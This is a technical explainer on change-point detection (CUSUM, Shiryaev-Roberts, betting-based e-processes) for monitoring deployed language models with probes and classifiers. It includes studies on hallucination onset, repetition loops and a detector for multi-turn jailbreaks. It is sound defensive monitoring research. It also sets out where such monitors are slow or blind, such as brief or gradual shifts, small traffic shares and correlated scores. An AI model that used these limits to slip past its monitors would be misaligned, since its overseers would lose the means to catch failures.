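For example, suppose scores follow a normal distribution, as a probe's output might before the function σ transforms it. Let x be the distance from the baseline mean in standard deviations. If the change raises the mean by δ standard deviations, then

ℓ(x) = x²/2 − (x − δ)²/2 = δx − δ²/2

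After the change x averages δ, so the information rate is δ² − δ²/2 = δ²/2. For a shift of half a standard deviation, ℓ(x) = 0.5x − 0.125 and I = 0.125. Six scores would move the sum as follows:

| Score x | Evidence ℓ(x) | CUSUM W |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.025 | 0 |
| −0.6 | −0.425 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.750 |
| −0.1 | −0.175 | 0.575 |
| 1.5 | 0.625 | 1.200 |

### A safe threshold and the shortest possible delay

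Setting b to the natural logarithm of the desired average run length guarantees an average at least that long. Wang and Xie (2022) give a short proof in *Sequential change-point detection*. The proof divides the run into cycles, each of which starts with the sum at zero and ends when the sum either falls back to zero or reaches b. Within a cycle, e to the power of the sum is the likelihood ratio of the cycle's scores. If nothing has changed, this ratio has an expected value of one at every step, because the average of f₁/f₀ under f₀ is the integral of f₁, which is one. Since the ratio is also nonnegative, the probability that it reaches eᵇ and causes a false alarm is at most e⁻ᵇ in each cycle. A false alarm therefore takes at least eᵇ cycles on average, and each cycle lasts at least one exchange, so the average run length is at least eᵇ.

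After a change, each exchange adds I to the sum on average, so the sum takes roughly b/I exchanges to reach b. With b = ln γ, where γ is the required average run length, the delay is

delay ≈ ln γ / I

No rule with the same average run length can detect a change much faster. Suppose a rule nearly always catches the change within L exchanges. The scores in those exchanges are typically about e^(LI) times as likely after a change as without one. Any pattern of scores that nearly always appears after a change must therefore appear in an unchanged stretch of L exchanges with probability at least about e^(−LI). But a rule with an average run length of γ can raise false alarms in only about L/γ of such stretches. So LI must be at least about ln γ − ln L, and ln L becomes small relative to ln γ as γ grows.

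Lorden proved this lower bound for his own measure and showed that CUSUM attains it as the run length goes to infinity. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM has the smallest possible Lorden delay at every run length, provided that b gives exactly the required run length and the scores are independent with known distributions. Tze Leung Lai later extended the lower bound to Pollak's measure. Lorden's and Pollak's delays are equal for CUSUM, because its delay is longest when the change comes at the start, when the sum is at zero. As Veeravalli and Banerjee point out, a developer can therefore simulate the worst case easily by starting with changed scores.

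### The Shiryaev-Roberts and Shiryaev rules

CUSUM uses only the most plausible change-point. The Shiryaev-Roberts rule, which Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts developed independently in the 1960s, adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change-points. Its statistic R starts at zero and follows

Rₙ₊₁ = (1 + Rₙ) × f₁(Xₙ₊₁)/f₀(Xₙ₊₁)

The alarm sounds when R reaches a limit A. For the six scores in the table, R takes the values 0.98, 1.29, 3.50, 6.23, 6.07 and 13.2. If nothing has changed, R grows by one per exchange on average, so its expected value at the alarm equals the average run length. R is at least A at that point, so setting A = γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ.

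The Shiryaev-Roberts rule minimises the average delay for a change that comes after a long series of false alarms, with the statistic restarting at zero after each one. This setting fits a service that runs for years better than Lorden's worst case does. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, reports that Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009) compared the two rules in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* and found CUSUM faster for early changes and Shiryaev-Roberts faster for late ones. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, found the same pattern when they simulated a shift of half a standard deviation with an average run length of 1,000. The delays of both rules approach the bound ln γ / I as the run length grows, so the choice between them matters much less than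 the information rate.

Shiryaev's own rule, from the early 1960s, starts from a prior belief about when the change will come. It assumes that each exchange has the same probability ρ of being the first after the change, and it updates the probability p that the change has already happened:

q = p + (1 − p)ρ

new p = qΛ / (qΛ + 1 − q), where Λ = f₁(x)/f₀(x)

With p = 0 at the start and ρ = 1/1,000, the six scores in the table bring p to 1.3%. Raising an alarm when p ≥ 1 − α keeps the probability of false alarm at or below α. If the prior is right and the limit on p makes that probability exactly α, no other rule with a false alarm probability of at most α has a shorter average delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a shift of one standard deviation with ρ = 0.01. Cutting the probability of false alarm a hundredfold, from 0.056% to 0.00056%, increased the average delay only from 18.6 observations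 to 27.6.

The prior can also outweigh the data. The delay of Shiryaev's rule is approximately |ln α| / (I + |ln(1 − ρ)|). If I is much smaller than ρ, the probability p reaches its limit mostly because time has passed. A developer who expected a change about every thousand exchanges and was looking for a very faint one would get alarms at nearly fixed intervals, whatever the scores were.

For Pollak's measure, statisticians long had only approximate solutions. Pollak modified the Shiryaev-Roberts rule to start from a random value, and later researchers used a fixed starting value instead. With either method, the gap to the best possible delay goes to zero as the run length grows. In 2011, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky still called the exact problem unsolved. *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (Tajer, 2026) characterises the smallest possible delay at any finite run length and gives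 a way to compute rules that come arbitrarily close to it. These rules resemble Shiryaev-Roberts, but the constant added at each step and the alarm limit can vary over time. In one example, with an average run length of two, an event goes from occurring in one observation in four to one in two. The best possible delay is 1.5 observations, against 2 for the best rule of the usual Shiryaev-Roberts type. For normal scores and a run length of ten, the computed gain over the best fixed starting value was at most about 2%. Developers need far longer run lengths, at which the older rules are already close to the best possible delay.

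### One false alarm in a million exchanges

Suppose a developer wants an average run length of one million exchanges and expects a shift of half a standard deviation. The safe threshold is b = ln 1,000,000 = 13.8, and CUSUM's delay is about

13.8 / 0.125 ≈ 110 exchanges

A threshold on single scores has to let through all but one in a million normal scores to achieve the same run length. That puts it at 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. After the shift, a score reaches it if it lies 4.25 standard deviations above the new mean, which has a probability of 0.0000105. The average delay is therefore

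1 / 0.0000105 ≈ 95,000 exchanges

The gap narrows for larger shifts. In the table, CUSUM uses the right value of δ in each row.

| Shift in standard deviations | Information rate | CUSUM delay | Single-score delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 110 | 95,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 28 | 11,500 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 340 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 25 |

Statisticians call the single-score rule a Shewhart chart, after Walter Shewhart, who introduced such charts for factory inspection in the 1920s. It is slow to detect small changes because it ignores all earlier scores. However, for a given rate of false alarms, it maximises the probability of raising the alarm on the first observation after the change (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*). Immediate detection is a sensible aim when one exchange can do serious harm.

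Most of CUSUM's advantage comes from combining scores, and averaging scores in batches provides much of the same benefit. With batches of 100, the average has a standard error of 0.1, so a shift of half a standard deviation moves it by five standard errors. For an average of one false alarm per million exchanges, or 10,000 batches, the threshold is 3.72 standard errors. About 90% of fully shifted batches exceed it, and the average delay is between 110 and 150 exchanges, depending on where in a batch the change falls. However, the batch rule can raise an alarm only at the end of a batch, even when the shift is large. If scores jumped by two standard deviations, a CUSUM designed to detect a shift of half a standard deviation would rise by an average of 0.5 × 2 − 0.125 = 0.875 per exchange and raise the alarm after about 16 exchanges.

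The safe threshold is also conservative. For a shift of half a standard deviation, a sharper approximation in Wang and Xie implies that b = 13.8 gives an actual run length of about 14 million exchanges. A threshold of about 11.2 would give a run length of one million and cut the delay to about 86 exchanges. A developer who trusts the baseline can find such a threshold by simulation.

### When only some of the traffic changes

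If all scores rise by one standard deviation, CUSUM needs about 13.8/0.5 ≈ 28 exchanges. Now suppose that only 1% of exchanges shift, perhaps because they come from a new group of users. The scores after the change then follow the mixture

g = 0.99 f₀ + 0.01 f₁

and the information rate is the average of ln(g/f₀) under g. For a small share s of the traffic, it is approximately

I ≈ s² × (e^(δ²) − 1) / 2

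With s = 0.01 and δ = 1, this gives 0.0001 × 1.718 / 2 = 0.0000859. Numerical integration gives a slightly lower value of 0.0000838, so the delay is

13.8 / 0.0000838 ≈ 165,000 exchanges

At a million exchanges a day, that is about four hours. The delay is long because the information rate falls with the square of the share of traffic that shifted. Shifted exchanges are a hundred times rarer, and each one is much weaker evidence because its score could easily have come from normal traffic. If 0.1% of the traffic shifted, the delay would be about 16 million exchanges, or 16 days. These figures assume the developer designed CUSUM for the right share and shift. A CUSUM designed for a shift in all traffic would do far worse, since its sum would still drift downwards after the change.

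The change is much easier to detect in the group's exchanges alone. If the developer could identify them, a separate CUSUM would need only 28 to detect the change, and these would arrive within about 2,800 exchanges of total traffic.

### Counting flags instead of scores

A developer may keep only a record of which exchanges the monitor flagged. CUSUM works on such records too, and a flag has a simple distribution, since its probability describes it completely. Suppose the flag rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. Each flag then adds ln(0.002/0.001) = 0.693 to the sum, and each unflagged exchange subtracts about 0.001. The information rate is

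I = 0.002 × ln(0.002/0.001) + 0.998 × ln(0.998/0.999)

= 0.0013863 − 0.0009995 = 0.0003868

With an average run length of one million exchanges, the detection delay is 13.8/0.0003868, or about 36,000 exchanges. The monitor would raise about 71 flags in that time, instead of the usual 36.

On a service with a million exchanges a day, this means one false alarm a day and a delay of 51 minutes. To get one false alarm a year, the developer needs an average run length of 365 million:

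ln 365,000,000 / 0.0003868 = 19.7 / 0.0003868 ≈ 51,000 exchanges

The delay rises by 22 minutes, to 73 minutes, while false alarms become 365 times less frequent. The increase is this small because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length. If a person has to investigate every alarm, the longer run length is probably worth the extra delay.

The flag example also shows that detection delay depends heavily on how much individual scores change. The flag rate could double because a new group makes up 0.1% of traffic and sets off a flag every time. CUSUM would detect that group within about 36,000 exchanges, but would need 16 million to detect a group of the same size whose scores rose by one standard deviation.

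### When the assumptions fail

CUSUM is optimal only when the distributions before and after the change are known, and developers seldom know in advance how large a change will be. If CUSUM assumes a shift of δ and the true shift is m, the average evidence per exchange is δm − δ²/2. With δ = 0.5, a true shift of one standard deviation gives 0.375 per exchange and a delay of about 37 exchanges, compared with 28 for a CUSUM designed for that shift. A shift of 0.25 gives zero, so the sum has no upward drift. For a shift of 0.1, a standard approximation for normal scores puts the delay at about 125,000 exchanges, compared with about 2,760 for a CUSUM designed for that shift. Designing for the smallest change that matters is therefore safer than designing for a typical one. Errors in the baseline also matter. If the normal mean is really 0.1 standard deviations higher than the developer thinks,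 the average time to a false alarm falls to about 125,000 exchanges.

Other methods estimate the size of the change from the data. The generalised likelihood ratio method tries every possible change-point and finds the size of shift that best fits the scores for each one. In theory, its delay approaches ln γ / I for the true shift as the run length grows, but it generally has no simple updating formula like CUSUM's. Limiting the search to a window of recent observations reduces the computation. Wang and Xie give the minimum window as ln γ divided by the smallest information rate of interest, which is about 110 exchanges for a shift of half a standard deviation and 2,760 for a tenth. They also describe adaptive versions of CUSUM, which use earlier scores to estimate the shift and weigh the next score accordingly. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that, at moderate run lengths, a simple CUSUM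 designed for the least favourable case can be significantly faster than the generalised method for some sizes of change.

Dependence between scores can weaken the false alarm guarantee. Suppose every score appears twice in a row, as could happen if a program sent each request twice. Each pair adds 2ℓ(x) to the sum, which has the same effect as halving the threshold. The guarantee falls from eᵇ exchanges to e to the power b/2 pairs. With b = 13.8, that is about 1,000 pairs, so the guaranteed run length drops from about one million exchanges to 2,000. Real dependence is less extreme, but exchanges from one user, or tokens within one exchange, can still repeat much of the same evidence.

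Xie and colleagues describe a generalised CUSUM for dependent data. It replaces each density with the density of the new score given all earlier ones, so a duplicate score adds no evidence. Under fairly broad conditions, it still guarantees an average time to a false alarm of at least eᵇ and approaches the shortest possible delay, where I is now the long-run average evidence per exchange. But the developer needs a model of how each score depends on the earlier ones, both before and after a change. A simpler remedy is to use a larger alarm unit, such as one average score per user per day. This removes the dependence among a user's scores within a day, but not between days or between accounts that work together, and it delays the alarm until the day's averages are in.

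The standard theory also assumes that the change is abrupt. If scores instead rise steadily, reaching a shift of half a standard deviation after 500 exchanges, the average evidence in a CUSUM designed for that shift is negative for the first 250. The expected sum then takes about 235 more exchanges to reach 13.8, so the alarm comes roughly 485 exchanges after the rise began, compared with 110 for an abrupt shift.

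A short change may never set off the alarm. A shift of half a standard deviation that lasts for 50 exchanges adds 50 × 0.125 = 6.25 to the sum on average, less than half the alarm threshold. The chance of an alarm during those 50 exchanges is only a few per cent, and afterwards the sum drifts back towards zero. Researchers have developed rules for such cases that maximise the probability of an alarm while the change lasts. Halme and Koivunen describe one that closely resembles a CUSUM with a constant added at every step.

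## How a learned score limits detection speed

The CUSUM delays above assume that the developer can compute the true log-likelihood ratio. An activation monitor provides a probe's score instead. CUSUM can add up these scores, but the delay then depends on how closely they follow the log-likelihood ratio.

### From a classifier to a CUSUM increment

Training a classifier is one way to estimate the log-likelihood ratio without knowing either distribution. Suppose a developer trains one on equal numbers of examples from before a change, with density f₀, and after it, with density f₁. Let φ be the classifier's output for an input x before the function σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. This output is called the log-odds. With the usual training loss, each x contributes on average

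f₀(x) ln(1 + e^φ) + f₁(x) ln(1 + e^(−φ))

The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to φ is zero, at e^φ = f₁(x)/f₀(x). The best possible classifier therefore outputs ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), which is the amount CUSUM adds for each observation.

Gong, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Neural network-based CUSUM for online change-point detection*, built a detector on this result, and later work on learned increments often starts from theirs. The idea is older. Moustakides and Basioti (2019), in *Training Neural Networks for Likelihood/Density Ratio Estimation*, had already trained networks to estimate likelihood ratios and applied them to change detection. The network of Gong and colleagues keeps learning while the monitor runs. It learns to tell recent observations from stored reference ones, using part of each for training and the rest for testing. The running sum is

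new S = max( 0, S + recent average − reference average − D )

where the averages are of the network's outputs on the test portions and D is a small constant. If nothing has changed, the two averages have the same expected value and D pulls the sum down. After a change, the difference between them should exceed D. This method needs no examples of the change in advance.

A probe for harmful intent estimates a different ratio, harmful to harmless exchanges. If a share s of previously harmless traffic turns harmful, the correct increment for each exchange is ln(1 − s + s·e^φ), where φ is the probe's log-odds, corrected for any imbalance in its training set. For s = 1%, an exchange with φ = −5 subtracts 0.01 and one with φ = 8 adds 3.4. Adding up φ itself would hide the shift, because two harmless exchanges at −5 would outweigh a harmful one at 8.

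### The delay of a general score

Let s(x) be any score, and let Y = s(x) − k be the amount CUSUM adds. The developer chooses the offset k so that Y is negative on average before the change and positive after it. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, gives the delay of such a CUSUM. The earlier proof of the false alarm guarantee relied on the likelihood ratio having an average of one before the change. For a general score, e^Y doesn't have that property, but there is a positive number ω for which e^(ωY) does:

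E₀[e^(ωY)] = 1

If observations are independent and the threshold h is high, the average run length γ is roughly e^(ωh). After the change, the sum reaches h in about h/E₁[Y] observations. Together these give

delay ≈ ln γ / I(s), where I(s) = ω E₁[Y]

For the true log-likelihood ratio with k = 0, ω is 1 and I(s) equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀, written D(f₁‖f₀).

No score can have a higher information rate than that. To see why, define q(x) = f₀(x)e^(ωY). By the choice of ω, q integrates to one, so it is a probability density, and ωY = ln(q/f₀). Every score is therefore the ideal score for some change, namely a change from f₀ to q. If the data actually change to f₁, then

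I(s) = E₁[ln(q/f₀)] = D(f₁‖f₀) − D(f₁‖q)

Divergences are never negative, so I(s) is at most D(f₁‖f₀). The gap between them measures how far the actual change is from the change the score is suited to detect. Itkin derives the same limit from the Donsker-Varadhan formula, a general expression for the divergence.

The loss can be large even when the score comes from good data. CUSUM detected the earlier shift of half a standard deviation in about 110 exchanges. If the monitor stores only whether each score exceeded a threshold with a 1% false positive rate, the same shift raises the share of flagged exchanges from 1% to 3.4%. The information rate falls from 0.125 to 0.018 nats, and the delay grows to about 780 exchanges.

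Rescaling the score doesn't change the detection delay at a given run length. Dividing Y by a number T divides E₁[Y] by T and multiplies ω by T, so their product stays the same. Temperature scaling, a common way to make a classifier's probabilities match observed frequencies, divides the log-odds by a constant and therefore can't speed up detection. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models*, a 2023 paper, replaces log-likelihoods with Hyvärinen scores, which don't require a normalised density, and multiplies the increments by a constant chosen in advance. By the formula above, that constant changes the threshold needed for a given run length but not the delay at that run length.

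The information rate I(s) also depends on the offset k. For normal scores that shift by δ standard deviations, I(s) = 2k(δ − k), which is greatest at k = δ/2 and falls to zero at k = 0 or k = δ. A linear function of the log-likelihood ratio therefore reaches the maximum rate only with the right offset, although Itkin's theorem is stated for any linear function. Applying the sigmoid σ also changes the rate, because σ is nonlinear, so a developer should normally work from the log-odds.

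### Detecting the first hallucinated token

Itkin applied this theory to hallucinations in RAGTruth, a collection of language-model responses in which human annotators marked unsupported passages. The test set has 2,700 responses, of which 943 contain a hallucination. The detectors decide at each token whether to raise an alarm, and the change-point is the first hallucinated token of a response. Their input was 33 numbers per token, drawn from text statistics, a language-inference model's judgements of whether the text was supported, and the log-probabilities that the generating model gave its own tokens. They did not use the monitored model's activations.

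Itkin justified treating the onset of hallucination as a change-point by fitting a Markov chain, in which each token's label depends only on the label before it. A faithful token is followed by a hallucinated one 0.4% of the time, and a hallucinated token is followed by another 90.7% of the time, so hallucinated passages average 11 tokens. Letting each label depend on the previous two, three or four labels improved the log-likelihood by less than 0.35% per step.

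Itkin estimated a divergence of 3.5 nats per token between hallucinated and faithful text. With an average run length of 100 tokens, the lower bound on detection delay is ln 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. Another estimator gave 2.8 nats and a bound of 1.6 tokens. Both bounds are rough because the formula strictly applies only as the run length goes to infinity, and because the calculation assumes that neighbouring tokens are independent.

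The detectors were much slower. The table gives their results at that run length.

| Detector | Average delay among caught onsets, tokens | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with normal distributions fitted to the inputs | about 41 | – |
| Linear classifier, threshold on single tokens | 30.8 | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees, threshold on single tokens | 17.9 | 40% |
| Boosted decision trees with CUSUM | 13.4 | – |
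| Recurrent network, threshold on its output | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

A recurrent network carries information from earlier tokens forward, so its output already accumulates some evidence. The fitted normal distributions did worst because they described the 33 inputs badly, so the increments were a poor substitute for the log-likelihood ratio.

Most of the drop in detection delay from 30.8 to 11.5 tokens came from a better score. Replacing the linear classifier with decision trees, which still scored each token separately, cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, two thirds of the total. Adding CUSUM to the trees cut it by another 4.5 tokens (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 7.1). Moving to the recurrent network cut it by 1.9, which is within the noise. When Itkin retrained the detectors with five random seeds, accumulation cut the delay by 3.4 tokens on average.

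Accumulation helped far more in the earlier comparison of CUSUM with single-score thresholds, but that example had a smaller shift and a much longer run length. Itkin's recurrent score shifts by about 1.3 standard deviations. If its values were normal and independent, then at a run length of 100, a single-token threshold would detect the shift in about 6 tokens and CUSUM in about 5. At a run length of one million, a single-token threshold would take about 3,300 tokens and CUSUM about 16. Itkin's result therefore doesn't rule out a large benefit from accumulation when false alarms must be rare.

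The 11.5-token delay also excludes onsets that the detector missed. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the response, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Even for detected onsets, the delay is about as long as an average hallucinated passage, and Itkin counts an alarm as a detection even if the passage has ended.

Some of the low recall probably reflects alarms that came before the onset, which count as misses. Itkin concludes that detecting onsets with few false alarms is intrinsically hard, but a run length of 100 tokens is a loose limit on false alarms. Responses average about 120 tokens, so it allows more than one false alarm per clean response. For the recurrent network with CUSUM, the share of onsets caught rose from 19% to 24% to 32% as the run length rose from 50 to 100 to 200 tokens, which fits the idea that early alarms lower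 recall.

Itkin attributes most of the gap between 11.5 and 1.3 tokens to the score. The recurrent network's information rate was 0.78 nats per token, less than a quarter of the estimated 3.5. Several attempts to raise it had little effect:

- Reshaping the score with a fitted increasing curve raised the rate by 12%, to 0.87 nats.
- Adding a measure of whether repeated samples from the model contradicted each other put an estimated 0.83 nats of new information into the inputs, but the retrained detector was no faster.
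- Penalising the variance of scores on faithful tokens reduced the variance and the separation between the two groups together, so the delay stayed the same.
- Running CUSUM on the best linear combination of the network's 64 internal values gave a delay of 12.7 tokens.

The inputs differ between faithful and hallucinated text mostly in their spread and only slightly in their averages. Itkin argues that a running sum of one score makes poor use of differences in spread, and suggests looking for inputs whose averages differ more, possibly from probes of the model's internal state.

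### When successive scores are correlated

At 0.78 nats per token, the formula for independent observations predicts a delay of ln 100 / 0.78, or 5.9 tokens, about half the observed 11.5. Successive scores on clean text were far from independent, with a correlation of 0.94 that took about 22 tokens to fade. 22 such scores estimate an average about as precisely as one independent score.

The growth of the run length with the threshold shows how much this correlation increases false alarms. Itkin calculated ω = 0.95 for independent scores, but the measured growth implied ω = 0.044. At the measured value, a tenfold increase in run length would require raising the threshold by 52, compared with 2.4 at the calculated value.

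Putting ω = 0.044 into the delay formula gives about 126 tokens, more than ten times the observed average of 11.5. According to Itkin, this is because the correction describes detection over periods much longer than the correlation lasts, whereas the detector caught its onsets within about half of those 22 tokens. The formula also predicts an average over all changes, while the observed average includes only caught onsets, which may add to the gap. A developer can't rely on either calculation for scores this correlated, and should measure the run length on long stretches of harmless text. The figures describe tokens within a response, and exchanges from unrelated users may be much less correlated.

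Overlapping windows create the same difficulty. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a monitor that scores 64 tokens at a time and moves forward by 32, so neighbouring windows share half their tokens. It ranks each score against reference scores from similar positions, turns the rank into a factor, and adds up the factors' logarithms, resetting the total to zero whenever it turns negative. The false alarm guarantee requires each factor to average at most one, given everything before it. The paper doesn't prove that condition and calls the result "CUSUM-shaped".

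### Activation probes and early warning

In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested activation probes on a failure in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its token limit. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A language model marked the first token of the first loop, and human reviewers checked the test labels. The researchers set each probe's threshold so that at most a chosen share of healthy validation responses would raise an alarm.

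De Negri and colleagues mainly measure how often the first alarm comes before the failure. Itkin counts such an alarm as a miss, but here it is the goal because it leaves time to stop or redirect the response. An early alarm doesn't contradict the lower bound on delay, because that delay is measured from when the monitored data change, and activations may change before the text visibly repeats itself. De Negri and colleagues trained their probes to respond from 256 tokens before the loop.

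The table shows results for ordinary linear probes that raise an alarm at the first high-scoring token. Each percentage is the share of failing responses that triggered an alarm, and the median timing is relative to the start of the loop.

| Model | 1% false alarm budget | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 43% early, median 38 tokens after | 66% early, 172 before | 75% early, 253 before |
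| Llama | 18% early, 250 after | 59% early, 137 before | 72% early, 368 before |
| Mistral | 8% early, 300 after | 26% early, 108 after | 38% early, 57 after |

All three probes raised an alarm on at least 99% of loops at the 5% budget and had AUROCs above 0.99, but the Mistral probe's alarms usually came too late. Neither figure measures how early an alarm comes. A rule that flagged only the last token of a response that hit the length limit also had an AUROC of about 0.999, although it could never give advance warning.

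The early warnings were less reliable on programming and medical prompts, which the probes had not been trained on. At the 5% budget, the share of early alarms fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. For Apertus it was 46%, based on only 24 failing responses. The probes still detected at least 96% of the loops. Response length may explain some of the warnings. On Apertus and Llama, loops typically began later than healthy responses ended, and as healthy responses grew longer, the probes flagged more of their tokens.

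De Negri and colleagues also trained small additional weights in the layers below the probe, which means running those layers a second time. These adapted probes flagged more than twice as many of the 256 tokens before a loop, but on the original prompt sources they barely increased the share of first alarms that came early. Many of the extra flags fell in responses that already had an early flag.

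A persistence rule raises an alarm only after several flagged tokens in a row. It filters out isolated high scores, so the developer can lower the threshold without exceeding the false alarm budget. De Negri and colleagues compared runs of 1, 16 and 64 tokens, resetting the threshold for each length. For the ordinary Mistral probe, longer runs raised the share of looping tokens above the threshold from 57% to 96%, but the median alarm came 108, 110 and 114 tokens after the loop began, respectively. The lower threshold produced earlier flags, but the alarm had to wait for the run to finish. Correlation between scores may also contribute, because consecutive high scores that repeat the same evidence do little to justify a much lower threshold.

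De Negri and colleagues did not run a CUSUM on their probes, but they describe a study that did something similar. *Circular Reasoning*, by Zenghao Duan and colleagues (2026), classified sentences from a model's last-layer activations and accumulated the scores. It detected 64% to 76% of loops before they started, typically more than 1,300 tokens ahead, but its false positive rates were 24% to 34%, too high for a direct comparison with the results at a 5% budget.

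### A running sum over conversation turns

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, applied CUSUM to activations across whole conversations. Their system looks for multi-turn jailbreaks, in which a user leads a model towards harmful content through a series of innocuous-looking messages. Before each reply, it takes the activations at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and condenses them to 69 numbers. Five of these measure directions associated with refusal, and a small network learns the other 64. A classifier turns the 69 numbers into a risk score r, and the running sum is

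new G = max( 0, G + ln(r/(1 − r)) − κ )

where κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. The system raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold. If G is close to the threshold, a second network simulates three further turns, eight times with messages from attacks and eight times with harmless ones. A large enough difference between the two sets of simulations also raises an alarm.

Yan and colleagues measured lead time as the number of turns between the alarm and the first harmful reply. On three collections of attacks, the lead averaged 1.11, 1.20 and 1.06 turns, with false positive rates of 7.9%, 6.6% and 8.0%. The best competing method averaged 0.38 turns on the first. GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations on the same topics as the attacks, so false positive rates could differ with real users.

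Removing parts of the system shows where the lead came from.

| Version, first collection | Attacks caught | False positive rate | Average lead, turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| Without simulated turns | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |

CUSUM reduced false alarms but slowed detection. Because the versions with and without CUSUM differ in false positive rate, the comparison doesn't show whether CUSUM would be faster at the same false positive rate.

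Because κ equals the average log-odds in harmless conversations, the increments average zero when nothing is wrong, but the delay formula requires a negative average. With a zero average, the time to a false alarm grows only with the square of the threshold instead of exponentially. This matters little in conversations of about five turns, but a developer who ran the same sum over months of traffic would need a larger κ.

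The measured lead also depends on what counts as the first harmful reply. Yan and colleagues used the first reply that at least two of three safety classifiers labeled harmful. Requiring all three raised the average lead on the first collection from 1.11 to 1.54 turns. Requiring only one lowered it to −1.53, so the alarm came on average about a turn and a half after the first harmful reply.

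## False alarm guarantees that need no model of the scores

CUSUM's false alarm guarantee assumes the developer knows the distribution of scores in normal traffic. But a developer has only a sample of past scores, and even a small error in the baseline mean can make false alarms much more frequent. Statisticians have developed alarm rules whose guarantees hold for many baselines at once, such as every distribution with an average score of at most 0.10. Researchers have tested these rules mostly on simulated data and on the outputs of classifiers and verifier models, rather than on activation probes.

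### Betting against the baseline

Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of wealth and bets that the stream has changed. Before each exchange, the gambler chooses a payout b(x) for every possible score x. When the score X arrives, the payout multiplies the gambler's wealth:

new wealth = old wealth × b(X)

The gambler can use all earlier scores to choose the payouts, but no payout can be negative, and the expected payout in unchanged traffic can't exceed one. The gambler therefore can't expect a profit without a change, so a large fortune is evidence of a change. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) sets out this approach and adapts it to changes that come late.

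The gambler's wealth is an e-process, a nonnegative running measure of evidence. If nothing has changed, its expected value when the gambler stops is at most one, whatever rule the gambler uses to decide when to stop. The alarm threshold is 1/α. By Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, the probability that an e-process ever reaches this threshold is at most α if nothing has changed.

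The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/α, or after n exchanges if that hasn't happened by then. The expected wealth at that point is at most one. It is also at least 1/α times the probability of having reached 1/α, because wealth is never negative in the other cases:

1 ≥ E[wealth at stopping] ≥ (1/α) × P(wealth reaches 1/α within n exchanges)

The probability is therefore at most α for every n, however long the monitor runs. With an alarm threshold of 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

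For scores between 0 and 1, a simple bet is b(x) = 1 + λ(x − 0.10), with λ between 0 and 10. Its expected value is 1 + λ(average score − 0.10), which is at most 1 whenever the average score in normal operation is 0.10 or less, regardless of the shape of the distribution.

### A bet on the flag rate

The earlier CUSUM for flags looked for a rise in the flag rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. The same likelihood ratio works as a bet. A flag doubles the gambler's wealth, and an unflagged exchange multiplies it by 0.998/0.999. If the true flag rate is p, the expected payout is

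2p + (1 − p) × 0.998/0.999 ≈ 1 + 1.001 × (p − 0.001)

This equals one at a flag rate of 0.1% and is smaller at any lower rate, so the guarantee covers every baseline rate up to 0.1%, although the developer designed the bet for exactly 0.1%. The rate may vary from hour to hour, as long as it never exceeds 0.1% given what came before.

The developer still has to find an upper limit for the normal rate. Suppose 100,000 independent exchanges from a quiet period contain 100 flags. The estimated rate is 0.1%, with a 95% upper confidence limit of about 0.12%. If the developer designs the bet for a rise from 0.12% to 0.2%, a CUSUM with a guaranteed run length of one million exchanges detects the rise in about 62,000 exchanges, compared with 36,000 for a bet designed for a rise from 0.1%. The guarantee depends on the true normal rate being no higher than 0.12%.

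Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, measured how often a monitor raises false alarms when a developer uses the estimated mean itself. The scores came from four text classifiers, and the monitor bet on their average. In simulated streams of 500 unchanged scores, it raised false alarms in 0.0% to 0.8% of streams when it had the true mean, 1.0% to 4.5% when the mean was estimated from 500 scores, and 0.2% to 2.2% when the mean was estimated from 2,000. The rates would be higher in longer streams, because an estimate that is too low gives the gambler a small advantage on every bet.

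The betting test was also slower than an older method. Leong compared it with a monitor that uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of recent and baseline scores. When both had the same 500 baseline scores, the older method took an average of 27.5 exchanges to detect an abrupt change, compared with 35.7 for the betting test.

### Never a false alarm, or seldom

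Ville's inequality limits the chance that a monitor ever raises a false alarm, while a minimum average run length only limits how often false alarms occur. A monitor with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm has an infinite average run length, because in at least 95% of cases it runs forever without one. This lifetime guarantee is much stronger, but it makes late changes slow to detect.

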